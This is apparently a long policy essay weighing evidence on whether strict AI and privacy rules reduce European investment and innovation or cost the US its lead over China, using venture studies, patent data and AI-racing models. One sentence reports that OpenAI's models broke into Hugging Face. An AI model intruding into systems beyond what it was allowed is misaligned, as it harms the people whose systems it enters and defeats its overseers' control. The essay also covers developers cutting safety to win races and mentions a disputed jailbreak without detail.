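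Exemptions also help less than they seem to. Liebl and Klein point out that start-ups want to grow, so they have to design for the full rules early or redo the work later. Large customers may demand proof of compliance even from exempt suppliers.

Governments could instead reduce the fixed cost. Participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop suggested shared systems for smaller companies, and mentioned that Singapore subsidises such companies' testing. If a shared testing service cut the start-up's $1 million bill to $200,000, compliance would take 10% of its revenue instead of half, and its product would still have to pass the same tests.

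## Have strict digital rules reduced investment and innovation?

The GDPR probably cost European start-ups some American venture capital, at least in its first year and a half. But the loss was tiny compared with the gap between European and American investment, so most of the gap must have other causes. It is too early to say what the AI Act has done, because its main duties either haven't started or only recently became enforceable.

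### Two predictions from environmental economics

Economists had a similar argument about pollution rules long before anyone proposed an AI law. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive factories to places with weaker ones. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed rules can instead prompt companies to innovate. The weak version of this Porter hypothesis is only that rules lead to some innovation. In the strong version, the innovation saves companies more than the rules cost them, so they become more competitive.

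Suppose a privacy law costs an AI company $10 million a year. In response, the company finds a way to train its models on less data, which saves $4 million a year. This fits the weak version, but the company is still $6 million a year worse off. The strong version would hold only if the company saved more than $10 million a year, and it is hard to see why a company would wait for a law before making such a saving. Supporters answer that managers overlook savings until something forces them to look.

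Some evidence supports the existence of pollution havens, at least within a country. Michael Greenstone (2002) studied American counties that faced stricter controls because their air failed federal standards. Between 1972 and 1987 these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties, though many may have moved to places with cleaner air. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the wider research in 2017 and concluded that strict rules did some harm to trade, employment and plant location, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The effects were small compared with those of transport costs or the quality of local workers.

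Environmental rules also lead to new inventions. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) estimated that the EU's carbon market increased regulated companies' low-carbon patenting by up to 10%. It is more doubtful that such inventions pay for themselves. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) describes this stronger claim as contested, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that the benefits didn't seem to outweigh the costs for regulated companies.

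Digital rules should drive fewer companies abroad than pollution rules do. A steelmaker can escape local emission limits by moving its furnace abroad and still export to its old customers. But the GDPR and the AI Act apply to companies that serve people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. A developer that moved from Paris to California would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. A developer would gain more by moving if a law covered development itself, for example by making developers liable for accidents during testing.

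Strict rules can still put European start-ups at a disadvantage, because they usually sell at home first and so have to comply while they are small. However, *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* points out that people may buy more digital products from abroad if they worry less about their privacy.

### American investors pulled back after the GDPR

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare deals for start-ups in 24 EU countries with deals for US start-ups, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The table shows their estimates for four kinds of deal.

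| EU deals | US deals used for comparison | Change in number | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by a US investor | Led by an EU investor | −21% | −13% |
| With only US investors | With only US investors | −19% | −15% |
| Led by an EU investor | Led by a US investor | −13% | −5% |
| With only EU investors | With only EU investors | −9% | −6% |

European investors probably pulled back too, though by less than the Americans. In Jia and colleagues' detailed results, the 9% fall in deals with only EU investors is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the fall in deals led by EU investors is borderline. In their introduction, however, they say the fall in EU-led deals was not significant, and NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the research organisation that published their paper, repeats this.

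Several details suggest that the GDPR was at least partly responsible. European and American deals had followed similar trends before the EU adopted the law in 2016, and diverged only when it took effect. Deals led by US investors fell by about 25% for start-ups that relied heavily on data, compared with 15% for others. This fall was also larger for start-ups that had never raised money before, whose ability to comply would have been hardest for distant investors to judge.

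The effect weakened as investors adapted. In the first ten months, the number of EU deals involving US investors fell by as much as 26% relative to the comparison group, but by the end of 2019 the shortfall had narrowed to about 15%. US investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, which gave them a partner who knew the local law. The data end in 2019, so they can't show whether US investors fully returned.

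Brexit could explain some of the decline, because Jia and colleagues count the UK as part of the EU. Bosio, Butticè and colleagues found in *How Brexit reshaped venture capitals market* that British venture hubs cut their investments in the EU immediately after the Brexit announcement. That was two years too early to explain a fall in 2018. However, the dispute over the terms of Britain's departure peaked in late 2018 and 2019 and may have put American investors off British start-ups.

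A boom in the United States could have had a similar effect. According to a chart in NBER's summary, American investors' monthly deals at home rose from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR, while their EU deals fell from about 80 to 50. They did invest in fewer EU deals, but part of the fall relative to US deals may reflect better opportunities at home. A US boom is unlikely to explain everything, though. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier paper by Jia, Jin and Liad Wagman, found that EU start-ups also lost ground to start-ups in the rest of the world.

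A revised version of the transatlantic paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), deals with both problems better by adding a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. Brexit or an American boom would distort this result only if it hit data-heavy European industries especially hard. In those industries, deals with US investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. This is good evidence that the GDPR itself deterred some American investors.

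Jia and Wagman disclosed support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a data policy group. This is no reason to dismiss their findings, but a replication by economists without such support would be valuable, especially if it covered the years after 2019.

### How much money did Europe lose?

Jia and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduced American investment in the EU by about $1.6 billion a year. The average EU country in their data received about $55 million a month through deals with at least one US investor. A 10% fall in those deals costs each country $5.5 million a month, or $1.58 billion a year across the 24 countries. Adding the smaller fall in deals with only EU investors, calculated the same way, would bring the total to about $2.4 billion a year.

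A loss of $2.4 billion a year would explain very little of the gap between American and European venture investment, which ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) puts at $1.21 trillion for 2015 to 2024. From May 2018 until the end of 2024, the loss would total about $16 billion, or 1.3% of the gap. Venture investment grew after 2019, so the true loss could be larger, but even ten times as much would explain only about an eighth of the gap.

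ITIF, the think tank behind the €31 billion forecast for the AI Act, has made the effect look larger than the research suggests. It reports that venture investment fell 26% relative to the United States. In Jia and colleagues' paper, 26% is the largest temporary fall in the number of deals involving US investors, while estimates of the fall in the value of deals range from about 5% to 15%. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), published a few months after the GDPR took effect, reported a drop of more than 50%, citing an early version of the research.

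A fall in investment is also only partly a loss, because some of the missing start-ups would have made money by using personal data in ways that the GDPR was meant to stop. Others might have built products that people wanted and that respected their privacy. Neither the number of deals nor the halving in new apps that Janssen and colleagues found shows how many of the missing start-ups were of each kind.

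### Did innovation fall as well?

Tomić and Dragičević think the harm from EU rules is largely a myth. They compared the number of relevant patents before and after each of the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies announced in 2019, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office.

| Policy | Patents counted | EU growth | US growth | Growth in the rest of the world |
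|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Computer security and cryptography | 23% | 47% | 40% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | 20% | 3% | 25% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | 98% | 79% | 102% |

European patenting grew in all three fields, so the rules did not stop innovation altogether, but patenting might have grown faster without them.

The AI comparison is the least informative, because its "after" period is 2021 alone. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April of that year, and the EU didn't adopt it until 2024. Companies had probably done much of the research behind the 2021 patents before they saw the proposal. AI patenting grew faster in the EU than in the United States, but slightly more slowly than in the rest of the world.

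Tomić and Dragičević suggest that companies were responding to years of EU policy announcements rather than to the law itself. They measure these announcements with a running count of policy documents, which can only go up. The count will therefore tend to correlate with growth in any fast-growing field, and AI was growing quickly everywhere.

The GDPR result seems to give the critics some support, since European patenting in privacy technology grew about half as fast as American patenting. But when Tomić and Dragičević counted only high-quality patents, growth was faster in the EU (71%) than in the US (44%). They treated a patent as high-quality if its applicants came from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. This definition favors Europe, because an invention by a French and a German company qualifies while an equally good one by a Californian and a Texan company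 does not. If companies in different EU countries were collaborating more, which EU research funding encourages, the number of "high-quality" patents would rise even if the inventions were no better.

These patents also don't measure the harm that critics worry about. The GDPR makes companies want better security and encryption, so growth in those fields would support the weak Porter hypothesis. But the companies most likely to suffer are start-ups that use personal data to build apps or target advertising, and many of them could have disappeared without affecting the count of cryptography patents.

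Tomić and Dragičević also used a synthetic control, which compares the EU with a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble it. For the GDPR, the best match was 70% United States and 30% Japan. After the law took effect, privacy technology's share of patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in the EU than in this weighted average. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the calculation for each of 11 other countries, as if it had adopted the law. The EU's result ranked third out of 12, which gives a p-value of 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the Green Deal and the AI Act were 0.75 and 0.58.

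None of these results is statistically significant. With 12 results to rank, the lowest possible p-value is one in 12, or about 0.08, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold no matter how much harm the GDPR had done. It therefore provides little evidence in either direction.

### Does regulation explain only 2% of the research gap?

Using data on 33 countries between 2005 and 2023, Tomić and Dragičević estimated that regulation explains 1.7% of the gap between EU and US research intensity (spending on research and development as a share of GDP). They attributed 51% of the gap to fragmented capital markets, 48% to the mix of industries, 34% to public research spending, 12% to the depth of venture capital and 8% to market integration.

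These shares add up to almost 155% because, as Tomić and Dragičević explain, the factors overlap. The figures therefore don't divide the gap into separate parts, and it would be wrong to conclude that the other 98% of the gap has nothing to do with regulation.

A bigger problem is that the 2% estimate is based on an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers things like state ownership, licensing and other barriers to competition. A country could adopt both the GDPR and the AI Act without its score changing much, so the estimate is for a different kind of rule.

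Tomić and Dragičević's own averages don't fit their further argument that the research gap widened steadily, from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, without speeding up when the EU adopted new laws. In 2015–17 the EU spent 1.98% of GDP on research and the United States 2.78%, a gap of 0.80 points, no larger than in 2005. By 2019–22 the gap had grown to 1.22 points. Almost all of the widening came after 2017, around the time the GDPR took effect.

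That timing is only weak evidence against the GDPR. European research spending rose by 0.21 points over this period. The gap grew because American spending rose three times as much, probably due in large part to heavy investment in cloud computing and AI by a few very large technology companies. Blaming the GDPR for the wider gap assumes that Europe would have had a similar boom without it.

### What has the AI Act done so far?

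Only a few researchers have studied the AI Act's economic effects directly, and they have had to measure reactions to the proposal rather than to duties in force. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined six years of data on approvals, patent filings and venture funding for healthcare devices that use AI. They found no sustained, significant change after the EU announced the Act. The one exception was OECD data, which showed a difference between the averages for EU and non-EU countries.

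This is mildly reassuring about the effects of uncertainty. The healthcare start-up that considered making music software instead may have been unusual, or others may have had the same worry and carried on. But the study can't show the effects of compliance, because the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices don't start until 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Makers of these devices were also used to demanding safety rules, so the prospect of more may have bothered them less than it would a company that had never needed approval.

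Start-up formation is an unreliable test of the AI Act's effect, although founders can react to a proposed law immediately. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, only 19 months after the Commission proposed the Act, and the boom that followed was centred on California, where most of the leading developers already were. The EU would therefore have lost ground in a comparison of new AI companies before and after the proposal, even if there had been no proposal. Databases of start-ups also take time to list new companies, which makes the most recent years look worse than they were.

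Total AI investment is even less useful. Very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026). Suppose European AI companies raise $10 billion in a year and American ones $90 billion, so Europe's share is 10%. If one American developer then raises another $50 billion, Europe's share falls to 6.7%, although European investment hasn't changed. Bertamini and colleagues warn about this problem with ratios in general, since readers can't tell from a published share whether the numerator or the denominator changed.

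### Are companies and researchers leaving?

Claims that strict rules drive companies out of Europe rest mostly on what companies say they might do. An organiser of the *AI Act Impact Survey* warned that affected companies were considering moving to places with more favourable rules. A company that opposes a law has a reason to talk about leaving, and most companies that consider moving presumably stay. The Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so those that leave may be looking for American investors and customers rather than escaping the rules.

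Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth $1 billion, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. This is a serious loss, but ten of those 14 years came before the GDPR took effect, and the figures can't show why each company left.

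Tomić and Dragičević claim that the brain drain of AI researchers runs from the US to the EU. They compared where the inventors of AI patents lived with where the companies applying for the patents were based. In 2022, about 98 patents from EU companies had inventors living in the US, while about 77 patents from US companies had inventors living in the EU.

These patent counts don't measure a brain drain, because they record where inventors live when a company applies for the patent. A French researcher who has moved to California to work for Google counts as an American inventor at an American company. The trend is also less favourable to Europe than the totals. Between 2018 and 2022, the number of patents that US companies obtained from inventors in the EU more than doubled, from 34 to 77, while the number that EU companies obtained from inventors in the US rose only from 81 to 98. Finding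 out whether researchers are leaving because of regulation would require tracking the same people over time and learning why they moved.

### Draghi's diagnosis and Bradford's reply

Draghi's report for the European Commission has become the standard reference for people who think the EU regulates too much. In it, he argued that the accumulated cost of compliance diverts companies' resources from research to paperwork. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology. In September 2025 he called for a pause to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has since postponed. However, in the report he also blamed Europe's weak venture capital market and the barriers between its national markets.

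Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe does not have to choose between digital regulation and innovation. She attributes Europe's lag in innovation mainly to an incomplete single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. Until a reform in 2020, a bankrupt entrepreneur in Germany could wait six years to be released from old debts, which made founding a risky company less attractive regardless of the rules on data.

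Timing supports Bradford, since Amazon, Google and Facebook were already dominant years before the GDPR. The EU's earlier general privacy law, dating from 1995, was weakly enforced and is unlikely to be the main reason Europe produced no company like Google, even though the United States still has no such law.

The evidence on capital is also strong. Since 2013 the US has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU only 11, according to figures that Jia and colleagues cite. European funds raised about $794 billion less than American ones over the same period. *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) recommends strengthening Europe's capital base, so the European Commission, which published it, seems to agree that this is a problem. The evidence on bankruptcy law is thinner, and Tomić and Dragičević leave bankruptcy law out of their calculation.

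Draghi and Bradford partly agree, and their explanations can reinforce each other. Deals with at least one American investor supplied just over half of the money in Jia and colleagues' EU data, so a rule that cuts funding from those deals by 10% reduces European start-ups' total funding by more than 5%. If European investors had supplied 90% of the money, the same reaction from Americans would have reduced the total by only 1%. Deeper European capital markets would therefore reduce the funding that start-ups lose when the EU adopts strict rules.

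One strict EU law can be less of a burden for companies than 27 different national ones. Soares (2026) found signs of this in a thesis on the EU's rules for crypto-assets, which let a company licensed in one member state operate in all of them. After the rules arrived, quarterly venture funding for European crypto start-ups rose by an estimated 7–9% relative to companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore.

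This increase went to late-stage companies, with no significant change for the youngest ones, which is consistent with fixed compliance costs burdening small companies most. The increase may also be partly due to events in the United States, where regulators were suing large crypto companies during the same period. Still, investors dislike legal uncertainty and may prefer a clear rule to a lenient one that might change.

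### How to test the AI Act's effects

Researchers can use existing data to separate the GDPR's effect on data-heavy start-ups from its effect on others, because the law affected some industries more. They can't do the same for the AI Act. The EU was also subsidising AI research and computer chips while it was writing the Act. Tomić and Dragičević found that public support and regulation rose together so closely, with a correlation above 0.95, that they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

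The AI Act's delayed duties offer a better opportunity to measure the effect on investment. From December 2027, a company selling software that sorts job applications will have to meet the high-risk requirements, while one selling software that writes advertisements generally won't. Researchers could compare funding for the two kinds of company in the EU and the United States, before and after that date. If only the European hiring software companies lost funding, the AI Act would be the most likely reason. Subsidies for AI in general would affect both kinds of company, so they would largely cancel out in the comparison.

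Researchers would have to decide which companies are high-risk before the duties start, as the appliedAI Institute has done for German start-ups. Otherwise a company that changed its product to avoid the rules would drop out of the high-risk group, and the study would miss one of the Act's main effects. Researchers would also have to allow for investors who reacted early, since the Commission published its proposal more than six years before the deadline.

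Even a well-designed study of this kind would be weak evidence about frontier models. A few hundred start-ups are enough to compare averages, but Europe has only a handful of companies that train large general-purpose models, so one large deal for Mistral could change the result.

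## Would strict rules hand the lead in AI to another country?

Safety rules that delay each American model by a few weeks are unlikely to give China the lead in AI, but rules that slow American research for years could. In Washington, a common argument against strict rules is that the US would lose its lead. The argument combines four claims: that safety rules slow a country's developers, that its rivals don't slow down too, that the rivals take the lead as a result, and that the new leader is either less careful or hostile.

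The argument works only if all four claims are true. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the previous ones hold, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. That could still be enough reason to oppose a rule if losing the lead would be very bad.

### The case for racing

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of officials and developers making this argument. In January 2025, David Sacks complained that President Biden had hamstrung American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. OpenAI has argued that state AI laws could undermine national security.

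According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has also warned investors that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less-regulated regions innovate and scale faster. The warning is weak evidence, because companies list almost any risk they can think of in a prospectus, and AI developers have an interest in lighter rules.

The argument that strict rules would hand the lead to another country is stronger if a small lead can grow. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic plans to use AI to develop better AI faster and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If the plan works, a rule that stops a developer from using a new model internally would also delay later models.

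How much a rule shrinks a country's lead depends on what the rule slows. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. A rule that holds back each finished model for a month, while research continues, cuts the lead once, to five months. A rule that makes research 10% slower shortens the lead by 1.2 months every year, so the lead disappears after five years.

### What the racing models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

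Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Each team therefore chooses the level where these effects balance, s = µ/(en), or 1 if the formula gives more.

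If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again capped at 1. A leader can therefore be careful only if it is well ahead. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
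| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on µ, which nobody can measure. A higher µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. More enmity between teams raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

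Racing can leave everyone worse off. With two teams, full information and e = 1, the winner avoids disaster only a third of the time. By the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team's expected payoff is one-sixth of the value of a safe win, compared with half if both took full care. Many supporters of racing accept that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes its opponents more likely to race.

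In other models, safety precautions slow development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, safe developers have higher costs and take longer to finish. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, a careless developer finishes a 30-step project in 20 rounds instead of 30. Only the careless developer bears the risk in this model, so it fits a failed product better than a catastrophe, which would harm others too.

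*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer, probably because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their pace to what they see each other doing. Real developers also adjust as they go, so I would put more weight on the newer result when judging rules that make developers disclose what their models can do.

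### When does one country's safety rule lower the total risk?

Suppose country A has an 80% chance of building a very powerful AI before country B does. A's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and B's a 20% chance, so the total risk is 12%. A then adopts a safety rule that cuts its system's risk to 4% but makes A less likely to finish first.

| Situation | A's chance of finishing first | Risk if B finishes first | Total risk |
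|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| The rule costs A a little time | 70% | 20% | 8.8% |
| The rule costs A most of its lead | 40% | 20% | 13.6% |
| The rule costs A a little time, and B cuts corners | 70% | 35% | 13.3% |
| The rule costs A most of its lead, and B takes more care | 40% | 12% | 8.8% |

If B's behaviour doesn't change, the rule lowers the total risk as long as A's chance of finishing first stays above 50%. B's reaction is hard to predict, and it can raise or lower the risk enough to change this result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is the most dangerous kind, so a rule that left the countries level might make B more reckless. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a racing game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also took account of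 what their opponent had just done. If governments behave like these players, China could become less careful if the US sprinted and more careful if the US showed some restraint.

The harm from a win by B matters just as much. If A's government thought a win by B would be as bad as a disaster, it would count the starting risk as 28% instead of 12%. It would still want the rule, but only if A's chance of finishing first stayed above 75%, so the acceptable drop in that chance would shrink from 30 percentage points to five. Two people who agree about how much a rule would slow American developers can therefore still disagree about whether to adopt it.

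### Would an American lead last?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation gives a country only a temporary lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over roughly the same period. Abiri's reasons include cheaper computing, published models and researchers who change jobs.

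Test scores probably exaggerate how much the gap closed, because the best models were nearing full marks on MMLU. In mid-2026, the Chinese models were still an estimated three to eight months behind. But Abiri's point still holds, because a lead of a few months is not the permanent advantage that deregulation is supposed to secure.

Even a short lead can be useful, though. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee describe an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Those five months gave defenders some time to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable tool. The committees say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity,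 but their example suggests a lag of about five months, which is only slightly shorter.

The committees also say that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, often through fraudulent accounts. If that is right, slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy, which weakens the claim that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did. A safety rule that made American developers protect their models against extraction could lengthen the American lead.

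Abiri also argues that good rules needn't slow developers much. After Congress let the US drug regulator charge companies fees in 1992, its median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator with deadlines can work faster, but a ten-month review would still be longer than the American lead in AI. Abiri's other example is Britain's scheme for testing new financial products under supervision, whose participants raised 15% more funding. But that scheme helped small companies win investors' trust, which is quite different from telling a frontier developer to wait.

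### What China's own rules show

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Developers must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public, and their models must uphold "core socialist values". Regulators can enforce these rules without fines by delaying a launch. Baidu waited about six months to launch its chatbot ERNIE Bot, according to research that Abiri cites.

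Approvals then became much more common. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Beijing had already dropped a broader licensing requirement from its draft, which Reuters interpreted as support for the industry. China therefore also seems to worry that strict rules could hurt its AI industry.

Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American developers while having to pass a check before launch that the Americans didn't face, which is evidence that such checks are not always ruinous. But they might have caught up faster without the check, and they could keep training models while they waited. China's rules are also mainly about content and political control, so they are weak evidence of how much it would burden developers to prove that a model can't help build a weapon.

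### Chips, money and researchers

Computing power probably explains more of the remaining gap than regulation does. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2025, according to figures Abiri cites. If a rule had made American developers use a tenth of their capacity for safety testing, they would still have had about nine times China's total capacity for other work. The United States also attracts far more private investment in AI, though Chinese state funding may offset some of the difference.

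US export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve this advantage. Abiri doubts that they work, because Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing abroad and learned to train models more efficiently. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for about $6 million, though developing the model probably cost much more in total. More efficient training also helps companies with more chips, so the American advantage still has value.

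AI researchers are hard to assign to one country. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China. A visa policy that drove some of them out of the United States could plausibly help Chinese developers more than a requirement to publish safety plans would.

These constraints have also changed what Chinese developers aim for. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their focus on other kinds of progress to industry constraints and government policy. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China is seeking influence through cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt. China could gain that influence without having the most capable model.

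### Would a Chinese lead be more dangerous?

The argument that strict rules would hand another country the lead is partly military. In July 2026, a tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek's technology, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Americans can reasonably want their own government to have the better models in a conflict.

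An American lead in AI doesn't prevent accidents or misuse. According to the House committees, attackers who breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese-developed hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. American developers were ahead at the time. A lead doesn't make American developers careful either, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Abiri's warning that a deregulated race spreads dangerous capabilities on both sides is persuasive for cyberattacks, because each side's tools can soon reach criminals.

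### What happened when Anthropic withdrew its best models

In June 2026 the US government briefly forced an American developer, Anthropic, to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). The government acted over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Opponents of regulation fear this kind of intervention, and Anthropic called it disproportionate.

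The order of 12 June was an export control, so it barred only foreign nationals from accessing the models, including those inside the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company said it had to switch the models off for all customers to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

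There seem to be no public figures on how many customers Anthropic lost. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions could reduce revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but that warning is about the future. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's rapid growth slowed in the third quarter, which began the day the models started to come back. The withdrawal may have contributed, but so could competition or the difficulty of growing quickly as a large company. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a few weeks of lost sales couldn't have threatened it.

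The episode is weak evidence about the national lead either way. It lasted 19 days and affected one company's newest models, which customers had barely started using. Customers who left Anthropic could switch to OpenAI or Google, in which case China didn't gain their business. A sudden order is also a poor guide to the effects of a published rule that developers can plan for. A permanent ban on foreign employees using new models would be far more damaging, because it could slow research.

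Usage records from platforms that let customers switch between many developers' models could provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether use of Chinese models rose between 12 June and 1 July and whether it fell back afterwards, though this would measure only the effect of a short interruption.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

The House committees' report, published on 20 November 2026, shows that American companies already rely on Chinese models. IANS reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot AI model, and this became public only after an outside developer worked it out.

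The committees attribute the growing use of Chinese models in the United States to price, flexibility and performance. American developers hadn't offered an open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on all three. AP (2026) also reported in July that Chinese models were gaining ground in the country because they were cheaper and open. The committees opened their investigation in April, so the trend began before Anthropic's withdrawal.

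American safety rules can't explain much of the price difference. Compliance paperwork costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The committees say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, with support from state funds and subsidised computing. American developers also mostly sell access to their best models instead of releasing the weights, at least partly for commercial reasons.

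Adoption doesn't necessarily bring Chinese developers money, since Airbnb and DoorDash say they have paid them nothing. But it can make companies dependent on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

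Regulation could become a bigger reason to choose Chinese models. A business that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or government does next, which may appeal more after what happened to Anthropic's customers. If the United States made open-weight release much riskier for its own developers, for example through strict liability, American businesses could download a Chinese model instead. The race argument is more convincing against a rule like that than against one that requires frontier developers to test their models and report incidents.

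## Do strict rules in one region change what developers do elsewhere?

A strict EU rule is most likely to change AI models sold elsewhere if developers would otherwise have to train a separate model for Europe. If a developer can comply by switching off a feature for European users, the product probably won't change in other places. The most visible effect so far has been on Europeans, who have received some AI products late or not at all. Privacy and competition law seem to have caused most of these delays, and there is little sign yet that the AI Act has caused any.

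### Comply everywhere, make a separate version or stay out

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In her account, the EU needs no treaty or threat for this to happen. According to Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, companies that want to sell in Europe have to decide whether to keep one set of standards or several, and one set is often cheaper.

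Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, work out which costs determine whether strict rules in one region change what developers do elsewhere. Suppose an AI product earns $40 million a year in the EU before the cost of a new rule. The table shows three rules with made-up costs.

| What the rule requires | Cost of complying in the EU | Extra cost of complying elsewhere | Cost of a separate version | Most profitable response |
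|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model on better data | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | Comply everywhere |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | Make a separate version |
| Giving rival assistants the same access to a phone | $60 million | $200 million | $10 million | Withhold the product |

A developer that stays in Europe must pay to comply there whether it offers one version or two, so its choice between them depends on the next two columns. Under the retraining rule, it keeps $10 million of its European earnings if it complies everywhere, but loses $10 million in Europe if it makes a separate version. Under the access rule, it would lose money in Europe either way, so it stays out.

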